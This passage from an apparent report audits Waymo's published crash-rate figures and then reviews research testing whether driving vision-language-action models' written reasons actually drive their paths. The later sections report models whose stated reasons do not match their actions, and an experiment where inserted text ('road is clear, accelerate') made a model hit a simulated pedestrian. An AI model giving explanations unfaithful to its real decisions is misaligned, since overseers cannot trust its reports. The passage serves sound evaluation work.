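The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, the same order under which Tesla filed its redacted narratives. The order applies if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Waymo's list gives each crash's federal report number and a true-or-false entry for each outcome, so an outsider can look up the report and compare. The form for report 30270-8750 lists the driver type only as "Other", but Waymo counted the crash because, according to the narrative, the car was driving itself.

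The outsider should also check in the other direction, starting from every Waymo report in the federal file and finding out why any of them is not counted under an outcome. Sometimes Waymo's rules exclude the crash, as when the car was legally parked, and sometimes the omission is a mistake. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), one download wrongly listed eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the published rates were correct. In October 2024, after feedback from two outsiders who had studied the data, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added a few crashes.

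The count of serious injuries needs particular care because Waymo relies on police reports for it. If Waymo can't get a report before publication, it marks the crash "unknown" instead of counting it, and recent crashes are the most likely to lack a report. An earlier version of the hub, with data through December 2025, listed 35 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 92% reduction. That implies three crashes, as the current figures do, so Waymo added no serious crashes to its count in six months when human drivers would have had about 20. An outsider should count the unknowns before accepting that result. If two of them turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%.

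Matching the files shows that Waymo's two lists agree, but Waymo supplied both. To find crashes Waymo never reported, an outsider needs police records, lawsuits or news stories. A fatal crash would almost certainly make the news, but a minor injury such as a passenger's sore neck might not. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any injury crashes are missing, because its sensors detect contact and NHTSA can take action against companies that fail to report.

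The miles are harder to check because no federal rule requires companies to report them. In California, an outsider can compare the hub with Waymo's filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission, though Waymo supplies those figures too. The result isn't very sensitive to the mileage. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in airbag crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

Dividing 80 airbag crashes by 271.3 million miles gives 0.29 per million miles, which matches the rate on the hub. A rate is more informative than a count when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crashes per mile fell.

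Counts of minor crashes also depend on the reporting rules. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report every minor crash. They generally must report a crash without injuries only if it causes over $1,000 in damage, involves a single vehicle or involves the automated car hitting something. Human crash records have no matching rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. Companies must still report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

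### How much three crashes can show

Waymo compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the benchmark should be the number of crashed vehicles divided by the miles that all vehicles drove. A common mistake is to use the number of crashes instead. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower number would make Waymo look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

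For serious crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, which gives the 58 expected crashes. To see how much luck could have affected Waymo's three, suppose its cars would have μ serious crashes on average over 271.3 million miles. If crashes are independent, the chance of exactly k of them follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

The 95% interval for μ runs from 0.62, the value at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77, the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by the mileage gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 crashes per million miles.

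The rate ratio, Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, is 3/58, or 0.05, with an interval from 0.62/58 to 8.77/58, or 0.01 to 0.15. Waymo's cars therefore had between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. This calculation treats the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles.

Waymo's share of national mileage hardly matters in judging whether its low crash count is luck. Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes over the miles Waymo drove, and Waymo had three, a difference too large to be luck. Sam Schwartz, a New York traffic expert, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that Waymo is like a rookie batter who gets two hits in his first five attempts and boasts about his average, since it had driven about 200 million miles while Americans drove almost 20 trillion. But the rookie's average is unreliable because he has batted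 only five times, and how often other players have batted makes no difference.

The interval accounts only for chance, though, and an error in the human crash rate could be larger. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes, and the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

### Why deaths need so many miles

A calculation like the earlier one for collision-free test cases applies to miles driven. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the chance of no crashes in m miles is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when λm is about 3. A fleet therefore needs to drive about 3/λ miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is below a benchmark of λ.

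Waymo had no serious crashes in three of its five areas, but these records differ in value:

| Area | Waymo's miles | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no serious crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 20 million |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 14 million |

The hub lists a 100% reduction for all three. In Atlanta, however, average human drivers would also have had a clean record over that distance about 15% of the time.

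In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the same rule to deaths. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have needed to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death. No company had driven close to that distance at the time.

City Journal counts two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the first, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. In the second crash, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck him.

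RAND's benchmark isn't ideal for Waymo because it counts deaths on all roads, including freeways. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), described below, has a closer one. In and around four of Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 285 million miles with two.

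Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and the chance of their having two or fewer is about 6%. Waymo's two therefore suggest that its rate is lower, but narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With no further fatal crash, the record would meet that threshold at about 285 million miles, which Waymo would have reached within weeks because it drives millions of miles a week. The company agrees that it has not driven enough miles to make a claim about deaths, which is why the hub combines them with serious injuries. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers that we don't know. That was a fair answer for deaths, but it is too sceptical for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

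### The IIHS study

The IIHS is a research body funded by American car insurers. Its July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started from 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded incidents that did not happen on a public road, those in which the automation was not driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes.

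Companies had to report far smaller bumps than people usually do, so the authors read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They classed 80 of the 736 crashes as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and included both groups in their count.

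Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. While driverless, its cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

How Teoh and colleagues read the narratives greatly affects the result. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372 of its driverless incidents, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human one, though that would compare tiny scrapes with crashes that people report to the police. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of those they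 had rejected, so their judgements were not arbitrary.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on two crashes. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely per mile to run into the back of another vehicle. They were also 40% less likely to be hit from behind, but chance could explain that difference.

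The study's analysis was independent of Waymo, but Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. Two of the researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had worked with Waymo researchers on RAVE, a checklist for studies of this kind. The decision to count "maybe" cases suggests that the study's researchers were not trying to flatter the company. But the study ends in 2024 and covers less than a fifth of the miles now on the hub, so it can't confirm the newer figures. Its researchers consider the method unsustainable because someone has to read every narrative and the fleets are growing.

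### Which human crashes, on which streets

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 74% figure understates the reduction, because Waymo's own count includes minor injuries that many drivers would never report.

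The choice of streets makes a bigger difference. Robotaxis spend most of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, using the map cells in the fourth data file. In 2024, this weighting raised its benchmarks by 18% to 29%.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's hub and the IIHS study both give 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and about 1.7 in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's figure is 4.6 and the IIHS figure is 1.3, probably because the IIHS counted the whole urban area around the city, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle. But the Bay Area accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so an outsider should check the map cells there first. If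 the estimate of human miles in a busy cell is too low, the estimated human crash rate there will be too high.

Using the IIHS rates with Waymo's newer mileage shows how much depends on these choices:

| Human rate used | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 183 | 74% |
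| IIHS rates with the correction, excluding Atlanta | 549 | 176 | 68% |
| IIHS rates without the correction, excluding Atlanta | 373 | 176 | 53% |

Waymo does much better in every row, even the last, which is the least fair to it. The dispute is about the size of the benefit.

Nobody can yet adjust for some differences, such as how much of the driving happens at night. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the data on human mileage are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's share is higher because it drives more at night, the benchmark is too low and understates its advantage. An outsider should also check that neither the crashes nor the miles include freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them only in Waymo's mileage would make Waymo look safer by comparison.

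### Empty cars and crashes without contact

A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in crashes were empty. The crashes caused only property damage in 81% of cases when the car was empty, compared with 55% when someone was on board.

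Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good argument, since empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag crashes. Another test is to count only the miles with a passenger. Even if half of Waymo's miles were empty and all the injury crashes happened in the other half, its rate would be about 1.35 per million miles, still 64% below its benchmark.

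Miles driven without passengers could also cancel the safety benefit by adding traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before they increased the number of crashes. Waymo miscalculates this threshold as a rise of over 80% in total mileage. Robotaxi trips that replace no human driving, however, always add some crashes. The net effect depends on which trips people would otherwise have taken by car, and crash rates don't include that information.

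The hub also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have caused without making contact, such as when one stops abruptly beside the parked van and the driver behind swerves around the Waymo and hits a cyclist. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers usually omit vehicles that made no contact, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. This is reasonable for comparing rates, but the figures then miss a type of harm that matters if robotaxis often stop in unexpected places. The federal order covers crashes to which the car contributed or allegedly contributed, so an outsider can look for these cases in the reports and list them separately.

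### The New York argument over for-hire drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all drivers, including drunk drivers and speeding teenagers. In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less car traffic, argued that this was the wrong comparison for New York because robotaxis there would mostly replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* claimed that these drivers were 14 times safer than the city's average driver, and that Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs.

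The claim rested on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles nationwide (0.014 per million miles) and 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles by the city's for-hire fleet (0.009 per million miles). If the true rates were equal, Waymo would have had three or more of the 19 crashes by chance more than a third of the time. One of its three was the San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla. Without that crash, the two rates would have been the same. The study reported overlapping intervals and acknowledged that the data could not rule out similar rates.

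An opinion piece in City Journal that favours Waymo identified a more basic problem. For the whole city, the study reported about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. For taxis and other for-hire vehicles, it reported 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal, which would mean that these vehicles almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone. The for-hire data came from a different agency, which counted only life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries. If for-hire drivers had the same ratio as the whole city, they would have had about 190 crashes with a death or serious injury, and Waymo's rate would be one-eighth of theirs. That estimate depends on the assumed ratio, because nobody has counted the for-hire crashes using the broader definition of serious injury.

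The researchers later retracted the comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note in Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The retracted analysis had also found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet, a figure City Journal cited in Waymo's favour. Waymo's supporters should now be cautious about using that figure, even though the stated problem concerned only serious crashes.

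The summary in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but still recommends that the city require a comparison with for-hire drivers. This is a sound request, because a robotaxi that replaces a taxi should be judged against how the taxi's driver would have done. Waymo says it lacks the public data to make this comparison across a wide range of outcomes. New York could provide that data by publishing for-hire crashes using the same definition of a crash as for other drivers. Even then, Waymo's record comes from other cities, and its spokesman's warning against extrapolating from one place to another applies to favourable figures too.

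### Whether beating the average is enough

A related objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, as Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues in its headline. A better comparison might be a sober, attentive driver in a modern car, but nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, came closer to this comparison by using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The study did not separate out drunk or distracted drivers.

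Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a lower average crash rate is not enough. The average can fall while one group, such as pedestrians, faces more danger. A lower average also doesn't excuse driving that would count as negligent if a person did it.

Waymo's figures address the first point for several groups. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The IIHS study is less reassuring about cyclists. It put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but that is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it. Neither source reports separately on smaller groups, such as children getting off school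 buses.

The second point is harder to answer with statistics. Waymo cites modelling by RAND which found that deploying cars slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a strong argument against banning the whole fleet because of one fault. But a company can fix the fault or suspend service on the affected roads and keep most of the benefit, so the modelling gives little reason to avoid those steps. Waymo accepts that a lower crash rate does not settle whether a car is safe enough, as do Teoh and colleagues. Waymo says its safety case addresses that question, so the auditor has to go back to the argument and evidence inside the company.

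### What other operators publish

Outsiders can't do the same calculations for the rest of the industry. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that most companies don't disclose their miles. The IIHS researchers found ten crashes involving Zoox cars that a person might have reported to the police, and 50 involving Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in 2023. Without matching mileage, these counts don't show whether either company's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

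Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes also can't be judged without knowing the miles driven, since 17 would be a poor record over one million miles but a much better one over ten million. Tesla publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving under human supervision, but these can't show how often the software would crash alone, because the driver may have prevented some crashes.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised miles. They also want one main record per crash and a ban on redacting whole narratives. These changes would not reveal how the software works. At present, the company that discloses the most gets the most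 scrutiny, which gives its competitors little reason to disclose as much.

### What a crash rate leaves out about a decision

Crash figures leave out near misses as well as successful stops. If a Waymo missed the pedestrian beside the van by a few centimetres without braking, the hub would record only a few more miles. The rate also combines every software version since 2020.

Even a crash entry reveals little about why the car acted as it did. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Suppose one car brakes for the pedestrian, another brakes for a shadow, and both are hit from behind. Both crashes would get the same crash type and the same true-or-false entries in Waymo's file. The narrative might mention the pedestrian, but it wouldn't show whether the software had detected her or whether the car braked because of her.

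## Testing whether a stated reason matches the car's decision

Crash narratives rarely explain why a car braked, but the text from a vision-language-action (VLA) model appears to. For example, "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van" gives both an action and a reason. Footage can confirm that the pedestrian was there, but it takes an experiment to test whether the pedestrian, or the sentence about her, influenced the braking. The right experiment depends on how the system produced the explanation.

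### How systems produce explanations

A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that most affected the output. It can be made with a gradient, as in the attack described earlier. If the pedestrian's outline is coloured, those pixels influence the path. The map has an advantage over a caption because it comes from the driving model's own computation. But it doesn't show how the model used the pixels, and the same patch could be coloured whether the model classified her as a person or a signpost.

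Other systems generate the explanation after the path has been chosen. A language model receives the scene and the path and writes a reason that fits both. That reason can't have caused the choice, although it may still be correct. Some models generate the text and the path in parallel, so the text doesn't determine the path there either. In OmniDrive, for example, the component that plans the path does not use the model's written reasoning.

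Text that a model writes before it chooses the path can influence the path. AutoVLA produces its reasoning and then its path as one sequence, in which each new piece depends on everything before it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence, and a separate component then generates the path from an internal state that includes the sentence. But that component also receives the camera images, so the sentence may not affect the path.

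A rule can constrain the car's path directly. If ordinary code makes the car stop whenever it detects a red light, a log entry showing that the rule fired identifies a real cause of the stop, even if the detection was wrong. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes an intermediate design in which a vision-language model supplies the content of an explicit constraint. An auditor can then see which constraint applied but not why the model chose it.

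### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to what produced the decision. The explanation that the car slowed for the pedestrian would convince nearly anyone who watched the footage, even if the car had slowed because the van's brake lights were on. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but to judge faithfulness a tester has to change something and see how the car's path responds.

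Text can also be useful without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves the driving. Writing a paragraph might help a model by giving it more computation before it chooses a path, whatever the paragraph says.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. This suggests that the reasoning was a by-product, but a model trained without reasoning may learn another way to reach the same path. To find out whether a particular model's path depends on the sentence it just wrote, the tester has to change that sentence.

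### The test step by step

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which a team at the South Korean university KAIST published in October 2026, does this for four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. The procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on a recorded scene and save its text and its path.
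2. Feed the same text back in by hand, to check that inserting text does not itself disturb the path.
3. Replace the text with an edited version, keep everything else the same, including the random seed, and record the new path.
4. Do the same with a harmless paraphrase, and subtract its effect.
5. Blank the camera images, and express the result as a share of the change this causes.
6. Restore the cameras, erase the object that the text cites from the images, and let the model write new text and plan a new path.

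For the street with the parked van, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | Text given to the model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | Whether the path needs any text |
| Filler | Dots of the same length | Whether it needs words |
| Rewrite | "Speeding up, since nobody is near the van" | Whether it follows a changed decision |
| Negate | "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to slow" | The same, with a fixed template |
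| Swap | "Turning right at the junction", from another scene | The same, with text the model really wrote |
| Paraphrase | "Braking because someone is stepping out past the van" | How much any rewording moves the path |

The distance between two paths a and b is the average gap between their matching points:

D(a, b) = (1/H) Σ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

H is the number of points. If a is the original path, a_T the path after an edit and a_P the path after the paraphrase, the effect of the edit is

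Δ = D(a_T, a) − D(a_P, a)

Suppose rewriting the stated reason to change its meaning moves the car's path by 0.9 metres on average, while paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.2 metres. The change of meaning then accounts for 0.7 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3.5 metres, the change of meaning has 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Without the paraphrase for comparison, a model that changed its path in response to any unfamiliar wording would seem to be following its stated reasons.

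### What the four models did

The team used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table shows the effect of each edit in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, and the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
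| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did, and changing the meaning made little difference. Replacing AutoVLA's text with a row of dots moved its path on DriveLM by 0.39 metres, while substituting a decision from an unrelated scene moved it by 0.01 metres. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

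Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning. The strongest edit, the rewrite, had 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the KAIST team considers even this a weak link between text and path. That seems too harsh, because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. By the end of the path, the rewrite had moved the car's position by 2.1 metres more than the paraphrase did, which can determine whether a car stops short of a pedestrian or hits her.

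Another figure in the same row shows that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence moved the path hardly more than rewording it did. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to treat the text as an explanation. Although a false sentence can pull the car off its path, on average the car would have taken much the same path without a true one such as "slowing for a pedestrian".

An unchanged path is also hard to interpret. If the cameras clearly show a pedestrian and someone inserts "the path ahead is clear", a good driving model should disregard the sentence and keep its path. The original, true sentence may still have affected the path, even though the false one didn't. These figures are also all averages. A mean of 0.64 metres could come from a similar shift in every scene, or from a shift of 6.4 metres in one scene out of ten and none in the other nine. To check the reason for a particular stop,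 a tester has to run the edits on that stop.

### Erasing the cited object

In the last step, the team erased the cited object from the video frames. They used software that also removes shadows and reflections, since a model might still react to the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. Reviewers discarded any scene where traces of the object remained, which left 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

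The models' new text never treated the erased object as still there, which suggests it wasn't just stock phrases. But the path didn't always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The truck therefore can't have shaped that path. The example shows that such mismatches can happen, but the team doesn't report how often they did.

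The test can also miss causes that the text omits, because it erases only what the text mentions. If the car brakes because of both the pedestrian and a crosswalk painted on the road, but its text mentions only the pedestrian, the tester has to erase things the text doesn't mention to catch the omission.

### Agreement without influence

The KAIST team also made a simpler comparison that involved no editing. It took the scenes in which a model's stated plan was to move left or right and checked which side the path ended on. The path matched the text in 187 of 202 cases (93%) for AutoVLA on DriveLM, 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5, and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1. Both Alpamayo results are close to chance.

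These results measure whether the text and path agree, while the edits measure whether the text affects the path. The two can therefore differ, even though these results seem to contradict the edits, in which the text influenced Alpamayo-1.5 the most. Text and path can agree because one causes the other or because both come from the same source. AutoVLA, for example, receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left at the junction, along with the images. If a model writes "turning left" and plans a left turn, both may come from the instruction, so swapping the sentence later changes little. The text may also influence the path without fully determining it, in which case the two can disagree.

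A team at Uber found the same split using different tests. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, compared what ORION and the Alpamayo models said about speed with what they did in the CARLA simulator. ORION's text and actions were compatible 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The team then took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive on an empty road:

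| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter path | Average change after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", over and over | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The passage slowed the car, but not because of what it said. ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same images.

In this comparison, Alpamayo-1.5's text often didn't match its driving. Near a crossing pedestrian, for example, its text and speed were compatible only 47% of the time, partly because it kept writing that it should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl. But the text did affect its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted sentences about a car that wasn't there, Alpamayo-1.5 travelled 20 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. When they placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted "road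 is clear, accelerate", it hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped without the insertion. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

This looks like a much stronger influence than the KAIST figures indicate, probably because of the scenes. An empty road gives a model no visual reason to brake, so little in the image counteracts the text. NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo on real video, so the model may interpret CARLA's artificial images less well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, though that result came from a single scene. The influence of the text evidently varies from one scene to the next.

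Disturbing the camera images also can't show whether a stated reason influences the car's path or only agrees with it. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise, fog and other faults to the images in 1,996 scenarios and found that Alpamayo-R1's path shifted 5.3 times as much when its text also changed as when the text stayed the same. But fog thick enough to change what a model writes may also change the path directly.

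### Left and right on a bend

The side on which a path ends is a poor measure of whether a car took its stated action. Over a distance s, a lane that bends with radius R curves sideways by about s²/2R. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo-1.5's paths. A gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres therefore shifts the endpoint about 4 metres sideways. A nudge around a parked truck moves the car by only a metre or two, and the car may have returned to the middle of the lane by the time the path ends.

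*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a real case in which Alpamayo-1.5 generated the explanation that the car would nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane. The lane curved right, so the car's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where it had been pointing. Within the lane, though, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the explanation stated. The KAIST team describes no correction for bends, so it would presumably have counted this as a contradiction.

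Endpoints work better for turns at junctions. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many were real turns. Alpamayo-1.5's ended 0.01 metres apart, and the examples the KAIST team shows are nudges. If most of the 155 cases were nudges, a score near 50% could reflect the shape of the roads as much as any fault in the model. Alpamayo-1.5 may still be at fault, but its score of 71 out of 155 should not count as evidence that its statements are worthless.

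Measuring against the lane gives a better answer. Yu, Feng and Elbaum had people use video of the scene to judge 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's statements, each paired with its path. They first set aside 50 statements that misread the scene, proposed something dangerous or made no sense. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the other 100. This isn't directly comparable with the KAIST figure, since it includes easy statements about keeping in lane or following the car ahead. Also, one person labelled most of the cases, and a second checked only ten.

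The choice of measure matters just as much when a program does the judging. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms when given the raw coordinates. When given positions relative to the lane, it caught 21 and raised four false alarms.

### A critic that rewards consistency

Developers can also train a model so that its text and path agree. Ordinary training for better paths doesn't reliably make them agree. Foutter and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, had a person compare the text Alpamayo produced in 200 scenes before and after it was trained by trial and error. The later version often planned better paths even when its text had stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement probably didn't depend on the text.

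They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that checks five links:

- Does the description match the scene?
- Does the reason follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the reason?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
- Does the path fit the reason?

The last check is needed because a path can match "slow down" without fitting "slow down to let the cyclist in". The critic was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 sample cases, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human raters 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The critic had a balanced accuracy of 87% and did worst on the links between scene, description and reason.

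The team used the critic's scores as a reward while training a driving model. On recordings from Germany, Gemini rated 61% of this model's outputs as consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini also supplied the critic's training labels, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini tends to rate as consistent. Another training method, which rewarded text for matching an expert's reasoning, reached 57% and described the scene more accurately.

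Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 sudden hazards into the images, such as a falling cyclist. Their model responded properly in both text and path 7.6% of the time, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. But this difference of five scenes to three could easily be due to chance, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

A reason can pass all five checks without being faithful. The links will be consistent if the text determines the path, but a model could also produce consistent links by choosing its path from the images alone and learning to write text that fits, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model would get a full score from the critic but fail the KAIST edits.

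### Binding the path to the decision

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) tries to close this gap by making the path depend on the stated decision. The Durham University model first chooses one of four speed decisions, with a target such as "slow to 4 metres per second". A fixed rule can then classify any planned path as one of the same four decisions. The path counts as a stop if the speed after three seconds is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, it counts as slowing or speeding up if the speed has changed by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed if it hasn't.

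A recorded scene contains only one decision, the one the original driver made, so a model can learn to copy the driver's path from the images without learning to use the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each training scene several decisions, each with its own path, and left out those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The images are the same in every version, so the model can find the right path only by using the decision.

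On recorded frames, MindDrive's stated decision differed from its planned path 66.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Commit2Drive, which was built from MindDrive. In simulated driving the figures were 83.5% and 1.8%, though the 1.8% comes from only ten routes. In one run, MindDrive's stated decision was repeatedly to hold a slow or moderate speed while its planned path had the car accelerating, and the car then hit a pedestrian. The mismatch came partly from MindDrive's training text, in which the speed decisions matched what the driver did next in only 40% of frames.

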